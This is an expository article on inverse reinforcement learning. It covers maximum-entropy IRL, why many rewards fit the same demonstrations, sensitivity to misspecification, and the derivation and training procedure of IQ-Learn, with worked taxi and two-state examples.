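# Recovering Rewards and Policies from Demonstrations: Implicit and Explicit Methods

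## The problem: inferring a reward and a policy from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. It uses demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of an expert's states and actions, to infer a reward function. This function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, so that the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Most IRL methods also produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that reproduces the behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes the reward function, and a program searches for a policy that accumulates as much reward as possible.

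Researchers disagree about how to recover the reward and the policy. Some learn one function and derive both from it, some train a separate reward model alongside the policy, and some fit the policy first and infer the reward later. All three approaches use the same underlying definitions.

### A taxi driver's decision problem

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces covering more than 100,000 miles from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They wanted to know what the drivers traded off when choosing a route.

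In their model a state $s$ is the road segment the cab is on, and an action $a$ is a move onto a connecting segment at the next intersection. The map had over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. The dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. On a road map each action has only one outcome, since a left turn leads to one particular street, but a robot whose wheels slip can end up in different states after the same action. The reward $r(s,a)$ is negative here, a penalty that combines time, fuel, stress and safety. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

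The last part of the problem is the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original value. Taxi trips end at a destination, so Ziebart and colleagues could add up the rewards along the way without discounting them. Tasks with no natural end need the discount to keep the total finite.

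One more quantity turns up in nearly every IRL method. The occupancy measure counts how often a policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

Some papers, including *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), multiply the occupancy measure by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to one. Without this factor, a policy's expected discounted reward equals $\sum_{s,a} \rho^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a)$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected discounted reward under any reward function, so a program can compare a learner with an expert before inferring the expert's reward function.

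### Why recover a reward at all

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the expert's actions by supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label. It needs no reward and no model of the dynamics.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how small prediction errors carry a cloned policy running on its own into states that the demonstrations rarely or never covered. Its predictions are worse there, so it drifts further and the errors compound. If a cloned cab has a 1% chance of a wrong turn at each junction, it will make at least one wrong turn in 100 junctions with probability 63%, and from then on it may have no example to copy. A remedy called DAgger lets the learner drive, has the expert label the states it reached with the right actions, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. This is effective, but it requires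 an expert to label the new states, so it can't be used with a fixed set of recordings alone.

Gammelli and colleagues use city driving to show the benefit of learning a reward. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection. An IRL method could instead learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which can also be used to choose a turn at intersections the expert never visited.

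A recovered reward also remains useful when conditions change. If the city closes a bridge, a cloned policy keeps heading for it, but a planner can use a reward that penalizes minutes and turns to find a route on the new map. A reward is similarly useful when the learner's body or capabilities differ from the expert's, since the expert's best policy may be a poor one for the learner. All this assumes that the recovered reward captures what the expert cared about and doesn't encode facts about the old map, a condition that not every method meets.

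A recovered reward can also be used to predict behavior. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a reward with 22 features (miles on each type of road, numbers of each type of turn) and tested it on 7,403 held-out trips. Given only the start and destination, the model predicted a most likely route that shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.38% for a baseline that always picked the fastest road. This is a moderate gain over a sensible baseline. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), by the same group, used learned preferences to infer a driver's next turn and the destination of a partly completed trip.

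Some people want the reward itself, to learn what the expert was trying to achieve. A policy that only imitates the expert well doesn't help with this. Biologists have used IRL to understand animal behaviour, as AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies IRL to payment fraud, turning the preferences behind the observed actions into explicit reward scores.

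### Experts who do not always choose the best action

Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed the observed behaviour was optimal and characterised the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, so it is too large to be an answer by itself.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform almost as well as the expert under the true reward even if the reward it infers is wrong. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, with a weight vector of length at most one. A policy's expected reward is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. If the learner's totals are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, the two expected rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$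 for every such weight vector, including the unknown true one.

Real drivers miss turns and change their minds, and many different mixtures of routes can then produce the same feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues chose among these mixtures using the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution over routes that matches the totals without adding any further preferences. In the resulting model, routes with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by $e$, about 2.7.

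Later work mostly states the idea one action at a time. The agent maximises its discounted reward plus the entropy of its policy, where the entropy in a state is $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$. This is zero if the agent always does the same thing, and largest if it picks every action equally often. Three equations describe the best such agent:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

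$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big]$$

$Q$ is the soft Q-function: the expected discounted reward plus policy entropy that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The top line is the softmax policy, which makes better actions exponentially more likely without ruling out worse ones. $V$ is the soft value, a smoothed version of the maximum. The bottom line is the soft Bellman equation: a soft Q-value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted expected soft value of the next state. (A temperature parameter usually sets how much entropy counts against reward. Here it is 1.)

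If the highway at a junction has a soft Q-value of 2 and a side street has 1, the driver takes the highway with probability 73%. The soft value of the junction is $\log(e^2 + e^1) \approx 2.31$, which is higher than the highway's 2 because the driver values entropy and so benefits from having alternatives.

That surplus is small, but it changes the probabilities of whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road and fork later. If each move is scored only by the best route beyond it, the two opening moves tie at 50%, so the forked routes get 25% each and the third gets 50%. With soft values (and no discounting), the move towards the fork scores $\log 2$ higher and gets probability two thirds, so each route gets one third. On the withheld taxi trips, the model that scored moves by their best continuation had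 an average log probability of −7.91, worse than the soft-value model's −6.85.

For any given reward and dynamics, exactly one Q-function satisfies the soft Bellman equation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves this by showing that each pass of substituting a guess into the right-hand side shrinks the worst error by at least a factor of $\gamma$. For IRL the equation is more useful read the other way:

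$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Since $V$ depends only on $Q$, the soft Q-function and the dynamics determine the reward. If the highway above leads to a state with a soft value of 3, and $\gamma = 0.9$, its immediate reward is $2 - 0.9 \times 3 = -0.7$. But behaviour reveals only the differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state, so many rewards fit the same demonstrations.

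The softmax rule is an assumption about the expert. No one can infer a reward from a policy without assuming how the two relate, as AIhub points out, and that assumption can be wrong. For example, if a driver doesn't take a new shortcut because he has never heard of it, this model would infer that he dislikes it. Economists who study sequential choices interpret the same equations differently. They assume that the agent always takes the best option, but that its choice also depends on momentary influences the observer can't see. Kang proves that the two interpretations predict identical data for a standard distribution of those influences, so it would be impossible to distinguish them from any number of demonstrations.

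### Maximum-entropy IRL and its double loop

With the reward unknown, the task becomes a game between two optimisers:

$$\max_{r}\ \min_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi_E}}[r(s,a)] - \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi}}[r(s,a)] + \mathcal{H}(\pi)\Big).$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the learner's discounted entropy. The expression is the expert's reward minus the sum of the learner's reward and entropy. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) calls this the imitation gap. One optimiser adjusts the reward to maximise the gap, and the other adjusts the policy to minimise it. Without some limit on the reward, the first optimiser could widen any gap by scaling up the reward. Most versions restrict the class of rewards or add a penalty on them.

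Chen and colleagues show that, when the learner is optimal under the current reward, the gap equals the average log probability the learner gives to the expert's actions, up to a constant. Solving the game is therefore equivalent to finding the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely.

The original procedure has two nested loops. The inner loop takes the current reward and solves a full reinforcement learning problem to find the best policy for it. The outer loop compares that policy with the demonstrations, adjusts the reward, and hands it back to the inner loop. For a reward with parameters $\theta$, the direction of the adjustment is

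$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi_E}}[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi}}[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a)].$$

In the taxi model, this means subtracting feature totals. If the simulated drivers cover fewer interstate miles than the real ones, the procedure raises the weight on interstate miles. It stops when all the simulated totals match the real ones.

The inner loop there makes two sweeps over the map. The backward sweep starts at the destination and, for each road segment, adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish the trip. The logarithm of that sum is the segment's soft value. This sweep also gives the probability of each turn. The forward sweep then follows those probabilities from the starting point to get the expected number of visits to each segment. The fit has no false optima when the dynamics are deterministic. For random dynamics, the 2008 derivation is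 only approximate, because it assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

Each adjustment of the reward, however small, requires another complete inner solve. Kang calculates how much computation this takes for the nested fixed-point algorithm, which the economist John Rust introduced in 1987 and which has the same two loops. One pass of the inner loop takes on the order of the number of states times the number of actions, and the number of passes grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A continuous state first has to be divided into a grid. At ten points per dimension, six dimensions make a million cells and twelve make a trillion. The inner loop also needs the dynamics, and any errors in estimated dynamics carry through into the solution. Even on a road map, Ziebart and colleagues sped up the fit by limiting it to a smaller set of reasonably good routes.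 Chen and colleagues add that the nesting makes training unstable as well as slow in large or continuous problems.

Later methods are largely attempts to avoid this double loop, and they fall into three groups.

Implicit recovery learns only a Q-function and computes both the policy and the reward from it, the policy with a softmax and the reward with the soft Bellman equation. IQ-Learn is the standard example. It has no separate reward model, so it needs no outer loop to update one.

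Explicit methods train a reward function with its own parameters alongside a policy. Some, such as ML-IRL, shorten the inner loop by running only one round of policy improvement after each small change in the reward.

Staged recovery estimates the policy first and then computes a reward from it, with no loop between the two. For example, in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first fit a diffusion policy, a model that generates actions by removing noise step by step. They then derive soft Q-values and soft values from the policy, and finally solve the soft Bellman equation for the reward.

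## Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Implicit, explicit and staged methods all learn from demonstrations, which don't determine the reward. Suppose an observer has watched the expert long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every state, and also knows the dynamics and the discount. Infinitely many rewards still explain the behaviour perfectly. More demonstrations of the same kind can't narrow them down, because all of these rewards predict the same demonstrations.

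### A world with two states

A small example shows the problem and most of the proposed remedies. It has two states, A and B, two actions, stay and move, and a discount factor of 0.5. The true reward is 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A, regardless of the action.

From both states, the expert can reach the same two destinations, so the soft values differ only by the immediate reward, and $V(B) = V(A) + 1$. The soft Bellman equation for A becomes $V(A) = 0.5\,V(A) + \log(1 + e^{0.5})$, which gives $V(A) = 1.948$ and $V(B) = 2.948$. Going to B is therefore worth 0.5 more than going to A (the difference of 1, discounted once). From either state, a softmax expert goes to B with probability $e^{0.5}/(1+e^{0.5}) = 0.622$, by choosing move in A or stay in B.

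### Shaping leaves the policy unchanged

Pick any number $c(s)$ for each state and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}[c(s')].$$

Suppose the reward in each state $s$ is changed by adding $c(s)$ and subtracting the discounted expected $c$ of the next state. In the expected discounted sum of rewards, these terms cancel in pairs until only the $c$ of the starting state remains, and the agent can't influence that. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studied this change, called potential-based shaping, as a way to guide a learning agent with extra rewards without changing its optimal policy. The paper also showed that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

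The proof for softmax policies is short. Let $Q$ and $V$ belong to the original reward, and define $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c(s)$. Adding the same number to every soft Q-value in a state adds that number to the logarithm of their summed exponentials, so $V'(s) = V(s) + c(s)$. Substituting into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for $r'$ gives

$$r'(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V'(s')] = r(s,a) + c(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] = Q(s,a) + c(s) = Q'(s,a).$$

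So $Q'$ satisfies the equation for the new reward. Kang proves that the equation has only one solution, so $Q'$ is the new soft Q-function. The factor $e^{c(s)}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels, so the policy does not change.

Conversely, two rewards that produce the same softmax policy must differ by exactly the shaping term above. A softmax policy satisfies $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, so the two rewards' soft Q-values can differ only by a number $c(s)$ that depends on the state but not the action. Solving the soft Bellman equation for each reward and subtracting the results gives the shaping term.

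Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, turn this into a complete list of the rewards that fit. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward makes the expert's policy optimal and has $v$ as its soft value:

$$r_v(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

The observer can choose any soft values and find a reward that matches them. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ unknown numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so $n$ numbers remain free. In the example, the reward has four unknowns and the policy supplies two independent probabilities. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces,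 where the reward can also vary freely on events that have probability zero under the expert's policy.

### The logarithm of the policy is a perfect fit

The simplest choice is $v = 0$, which makes the reward $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. The exponentials of these rewards are the action probabilities, which sum to one, so the soft value, the logarithm of that sum, is zero in every state. The soft Q-function therefore equals the reward, and its softmax is the expert's policy.

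Behavioural cloning estimates these probabilities, and taking their logarithms gives a reward with the highest possible likelihood. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves this and uses it as the starting point for a recovery method. Without further restrictions on the reward, a method has no basis for choosing the true reward over this one.

The table gives the true reward, the log-policy reward and a third reward that also fits the demonstrations. The third comes from swapping the two soft values, so that $v(A) = 2.948$ and $v(B) = 1.948$.

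| State | Action | Leads to | Expert's probability | True reward | Log-policy reward | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0.378 | 0 | −0.974 | 0.5 |
| A | move | B | 0.622 | 0 | −0.474 | 1.5 |
| B | stay | B | 0.622 | 1 | −0.474 | 0.5 |
| B | move | A | 0.378 | 1 | −0.974 | −0.5 |

The log-policy reward has zero correlation with the true reward. In both states, it assigns −0.474 to the action leading to B and −0.974 to the other, while the true reward depends only on the state. The third reward has a correlation of −0.71 with the true reward. It is higher on average in A than in B, yet an agent that maximises it chooses the action leading to B 62.2% of the time. A reward can therefore reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly and still be uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with the true reward.

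If the two actions swap effects, stay leads to the other state and move keeps the agent where it is. An agent with the true reward adapts and still goes to B with probability 0.622, but an agent with the log-policy reward goes to A with that probability. The log-policy reward contains only the cloned policy. Its soft value is zero whatever the dynamics and the discount, as derived above, so the agent still chooses move in A and stay in B with the old probabilities. The two agents also differ if only the discount changes. At a discount of 0.9, the agent with the true reward goes to B with probability 0.711, while the agent with the log-policy reward still does so with probability 0.622.

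### When the true reward matters

For one important purpose, none of this does any harm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, while the dynamics and the discount stay fixed, all fitting rewards agree on the difference in value between any two policies from the same state:

$$V^{\pi_1}_{r'}(s) - V^{\pi_2}_{r'}(s) = V^{\pi_1}_{r}(s) - V^{\pi_2}_{r}(s).$$

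Here $V^{\pi}_{r}(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from following $\pi$ from $s$, excluding entropy. Shaping adds the same $c(s)$ to every policy's value at $s$, so $c(s)$ cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from another's.

In the example, starting from A, a policy that always heads for B is worth 1 under the true reward, and one that always heads for A is worth 0. Under the log-policy reward they are worth −0.948 and −1.948, so the difference is still 1. If the softmax model is right, a company can therefore use the log-policy reward to determine correctly whether a new dispatch policy would serve its drivers' preferences better than the present one on the same roads.

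The two rewards stop agreeing when the dynamics change. In the swapped world, the policy that heads for B is still worth 1 more than its rival under the true reward, but it is worth 1 less under the log-policy reward. Changing the discount has a similar but smaller effect. Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique in economics, which says that patterns in people's past decisions are a poor guide to what they will do under new rules, because those decisions were adapted to the old rules.

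Exact recovery also matters to anyone who wants to interpret the reward. The theorem compares policies from a given state, not the states themselves. An agent is better off in B than in A under the true reward, but equally well off in both under the log-policy reward. A biologist who used the log-policy reward to find out what an animal wants would conclude that the animal doesn't care where it is.

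### What else would identify the reward

Observing the same expert under different conditions can narrow down the reward. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward but different dynamics or discounts. Each agent's policy alone leaves its soft values undetermined, but because the agents share a reward, a system of linear equations links their values. If the environments differ enough that these equations leave only trivial freedom, then either no reward fits both agents or the reward is unique up to an added constant. That constant can't be determined from any policy, since adding the same amount to every reward never changes what the agent does.

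The original and swapped worlds differ enough to identify the reward up to a constant. An expert with the true reward goes to B in both, which rules out the log-policy reward, and solving the four equations leaves only the true reward plus a constant. Watching the expert in the original world at discounts of 0.5 and 0.9 would also work. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to check in practice. Cao and colleagues point out that with real data, if the two environments are nearly alike, the equations are ill-conditioned, and small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

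A known deadline can also be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Suppose the two-state expert has a fixed number of steps left and nothing afterwards counts. On the last step, only the immediate reward matters, and the expert picks stay and move equally often, so the reward can't depend on the action. One step earlier, the expert heads for B with probability 0.622, so B's last-step value, discounted once, exceeds A's by 0.5. Dividing by the discount factor of 0.5 shows that B's reward is 1 higher than A's.

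Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when demonstrations from maximum-entropy experts identify the reward in deterministic environments. They draw a graph with a node for each state and action and an arrow for each possible transition. If every node can reach every other, demonstrations with a long enough deadline identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. Such a graph is always aperiodic if there is at least one place where the agent can stand still. They therefore advise a neuroscientist studying mice in a maze to let the mouse stay where it is.

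This result doesn't contradict the negative result above, because it assumes a finite horizon and a reward that doesn't change over time. It relies on the last step, which doesn't exist without a deadline. Randomness can also prevent the observer from identifying the reward. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where every action leads to a uniformly random state. The agent has no influence on where it goes, so it chooses actions at random even if one state has a much higher reward than the others. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random dynamics if the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects on which states it visits. They note that the observer then needs many short recordings, because a single long recording has only one ending.

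Other remedies add assumptions about the reward instead of observations. A normalisation, such as a known reward for one action, selects a single reward from the family that fits the demonstrations. Under suitable conditions, requiring the reward to depend only on the state does the same.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares what an observer can learn from different kinds of data, assuming unlimited amounts of each. A softmax expert is more informative than one who always acts optimally, because how often it makes mistakes depends on how much reward is at stake. If the two-state expert always went to B, the observer couldn't tell a reward of 1 in B from a reward of 2, but a softmax expert would go there with probability 0.622 if the reward were 1 and 0.731 if it were 2. Noisy human comparisons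 between pieces of behaviour are more informative still, and in principle determine the reward of every transition. But that conclusion depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on an ideal dataset that includes comparisons of single steps with doing nothing.

Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state, $r(s,a,s')$. This adds a second ambiguity, because behaviour depends only on the reward's average over possible next states. In the original two-state world, choosing stay in A never leads to B, so the reward for that transition can be anything. In the swapped world, that transition happens every time the agent chooses stay in A. They prove more generally that a reward learned under one set of dynamics is essentially unconstrained wherever the new dynamics differ, so fitting the behaviour can't guarantee that the reward will transfer. The result is this strong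 because the reward depends on the next state. Rewards of the form $r(s,a)$ avoid the second ambiguity, but shaping alone still causes the failure in the example.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

All these results assume that the observer knows how the expert turns rewards into actions. The observer can't test that assumption with demonstrations from only one environment, because the softmax model can fit any policy that gives every action some probability. Setting the reward to the log of the policy gives a perfect fit, even if the expert is confused or badly informed.

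Learning the expert's decision rule from the same demonstrations doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that inferring the reward and the decision rule together, with a preference for the simplest combination, always admits degenerate solutions.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how far an expert may depart from each standard model of expert behavior before the inferences fail. It treats an inferred reward as either equivalent to the true one or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the error, using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is zero exactly when two rewards rank all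 policies in the same order.

An observer who assumes the wrong temperature, and so misjudges how random the expert is, infers a reward that is too large or too small but still ranks policies correctly. But Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount or the dynamics, however slight, the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, and two rewards at that distance are close to unrelated.

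A small error can do this in the two-state world. Suppose the expert discounts at 0.5 but the observer assumes 0.6. The observer then concludes that adding $c(s) - 0.6\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$ to the reward would not change the expert's behaviour, and may add it to the log-policy reward with $c = 10$ in B and 0 in A. The result fits the demonstrations perfectly under the assumed discount. At the true discount, the terms no longer cancel, leaving a net penalty of 1 for every arrival in B. An agent that maximises this reward with a discount of 0.5 goes to A with probability 0.622.

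Even with the right discount and dynamics, slight errors in the observed policy can lead to a very different reward. An expert with a reward of 0.01 in B goes to B with probability 0.501. If the reward is in A instead, that probability is 0.499. The two experts have opposite preferences, but telling them apart would take a very large number of demonstrations. Skalse and Abate show that every continuous model of the expert has this weakness.

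These are worst cases. The observer above had to choose a peculiar reward from the family, and a modest restriction on the reward would have excluded it. Skalse and Abate agree that restrictions could help, as long as the true reward satisfies them. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. So it seems that a nearly correct model will often give a useful reward, but nobody can guarantee this without further restrictions.

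This sensitivity to the discount is a problem because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and much behavioural research suggests that people don't discount by a constant factor. They tend to discount hyperbolically, caring a lot about a one-day delay now and much less about the same delay a year from now. A more realistic model of discounting doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that such agents have their own versions of potential-based shaping.

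### Returning every reward that fits

Demonstrations narrow the reward down only to a set, so some researchers try to estimate the whole set. This feasible reward set, which Ng and Russell characterised in 2000, contains every reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), Metelli and colleagues were the first to analyse how many samples it takes to estimate the set when the learner can explore the environment. Later work on learning from fixed recordings instead estimates a subset and a superset of the feasible set, and shows that these are the tightest ones a program can learn.

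*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to several imperfect experts. Each expert has a declared limit $\varepsilon$ on how far their expected reward falls short of the best possible. The method keeps the rewards under which every expert's shortfall is within that expert's limit. It needs no softmax or other model of how people make mistakes. The constraints are linear when written in terms of occupancy measures, so a standard linear program can search the set.

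Adding another expert can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that it must shrink if the new expert visits enough new states and actions and has a small enough declared shortfall. This sufficient condition is strict. If the earlier experts covered 100 state-action pairs and the new expert spends 10% of their discounted time outside those pairs, the declared shortfall has to be below 0.001, on a scale where the rewards sum to one.

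Imperfect experts can still be very informative together. If some mixture of their occupancy measures is close to the optimal one, and the declared shortfalls are small, then the optimal policy performs nearly as well as possible under every reward in the set. Even when no expert is close to optimal, experts who perform poorly in different ways can together rule out wrong rewards, because a wrong reward would make at least one of them look worse than declared. Kim and colleagues also construct datasets on which maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods keep making a sizeable error while the error bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small. The guarantees depend on the declared limits being correct, because the method may throw out the true reward if an expert is worse than declared.

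Training an agent usually requires a single reward, so the user also has to choose one from the feasible set. Every feasible set still includes a reward that assigns the same value to everything, and a linear program may well return it. For softmax experts, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one reward from the shaping family. Lazzati and Metelli, whose work Kim and colleagues build on, use the centroid of the feasible set. Neither rule adds evidence about which reward the expert had.

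## The case for implicit recovery: one Q-function for both reward and policy

Many rewards can fit the same demonstrations, so choosing one requires a rule. Implicit methods build that rule into the training of a soft Q-function. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) developed the standard version, *IQ-Learn*. They attribute much of the difficulty of earlier methods to training a reward model and a policy against each other, a process that small implementation details can make unstable.

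A single Q-function removes this contest. Garg and colleagues add that their method adds fewer than 15 lines of code to a standard soft Q-learning program, that most default settings carry over, and that the new optimisation problem has a unique solution. Infinitely many rewards fit the same behaviour, but the solution is unique because the method penalises the reward, and this penalty largely determines which reward the method recovers.

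### From a two-player game to one maximisation

Garg and colleagues start from the maximum-entropy game over the imitation gap (the expert's reward minus the learner's reward and entropy) and subtract a penalty $\psi(r)$ from it. Their occupancy measures include the factor $1-\gamma$, so each expectation below is an ordinary average. Their main penalty is the expert's average squared reward divided by $4\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ means a weaker penalty. They call it the chi-squared penalty because the game then minimises the chi-squared divergence, which gauges how far apart the expert's and learner's occupancy measures are.

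The first step swaps the reward for a Q-function. For any policy $\pi$, let

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

which is the average Q-value plus the entropy when $\pi$ picks the action. The inverse soft Bellman operator then converts a Q-function into a reward:

$$(\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s').$$

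If $\pi$ is the softmax of $Q$, then $V^{\pi}$ is the soft value, and this is the soft Bellman equation solved for the reward. The general form also applies to policies that are not yet the softmax of the current $Q$.

For a fixed policy, the operator is one-to-one. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and let $P^{\pi}$ be the matrix of probabilities of going from one state-action pair to the next under $\pi$. Then $r = Q - \gamma P^{\pi}(Q - \log \pi)$, and solving for $Q$ gives

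$$Q = \log \pi + (I - \gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}(r - \log \pi).$$

The inverse exists because each row of $P^{\pi}$ sums to one and $\gamma$ is below one, so the series $I + \gamma P^{\pi} + \gamma^2 (P^{\pi})^2 + \dots$ converges. Every reward therefore corresponds to exactly one Q-function, and searching over Q-functions is equivalent to searching over rewards. Demonstrations are still ambiguous, because many Q-functions share the same softmax policy.

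The second step gets rid of the learner's occupancy measure. The learner's average reward plus entropy is what $V^{\pi}$ measures from the starting state $s_0$, up to the factor $1-\gamma$. Writing $\varphi(x) = x - x^2/(4\alpha)$ to combine the reward with its penalty, the game becomes

$$\max_{Q}\ \min_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi_E}}\big[\varphi\big((\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q)(s,a)\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V^{\pi}(s_0)].$$

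The policy now appears only through $V^{\pi}$, which enters with a minus sign both here and inside the operator. As long as $\varphi$ is increasing, the best policy is the one that makes $V^{\pi}$ as large as possible. Its value can also be written as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\,Q(s,\cdot)\big).$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The softmax policy therefore gives the highest value in every state at once, and the inner loop of reinforcement learning reduces to a formula. Substituting it leaves a maximisation over $Q$ alone, with $V$ as the ordinary soft value:

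$$\max_{Q}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi_E}}\big[\varphi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)].$$

If $\varphi$ is concave and never decreases, this objective is concave in $Q$, because the soft value is convex and appears with a minus sign. An optimiser that works on a table of Q-values then can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. The chi-squared penalty doesn't meet the condition, since $x - x^2/(4\alpha)$ peaks at $x = 2\alpha$ and then falls. For that case, Garg and colleagues prove the weaker result that the game still has exactly one saddle point, a Q-function and a policy that neither player can improve on, and that no reward there exceeds $2\alpha$. Deep versions of the method lose the concavity guarantee, because the objective is concave in the Q-values but not in the weights of a neural network that computes them.

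### Training and reading off the reward

With a finite set of actions, training proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a network that outputs a Q-value for each action in a state.
2. Draw a batch of transitions $(s,a,s')$ from the demonstrations. If the learner can act in the environment, store its own transitions too and draw an equal number of those.
3. Compute the soft values $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ from the network's outputs.
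4. For each expert transition, compute the implied reward $x = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, and average $x - x^2/(4\alpha)$.
5. Subtract the average of $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$ over the batch.
6. Adjust the weights to increase the result, and go back to step 2.

Step 5 replaces the starting-state term. Along any policy's trajectories, the terms in step 5 cancel as shaping terms do, leaving only the value of the starting state, so the two quantities are equal on average. Garg and colleagues found that the network overfit its values at the starting states when they used those states directly. In the offline version, where the learner can't act in the environment, step 5 averages over the demonstrations alone.

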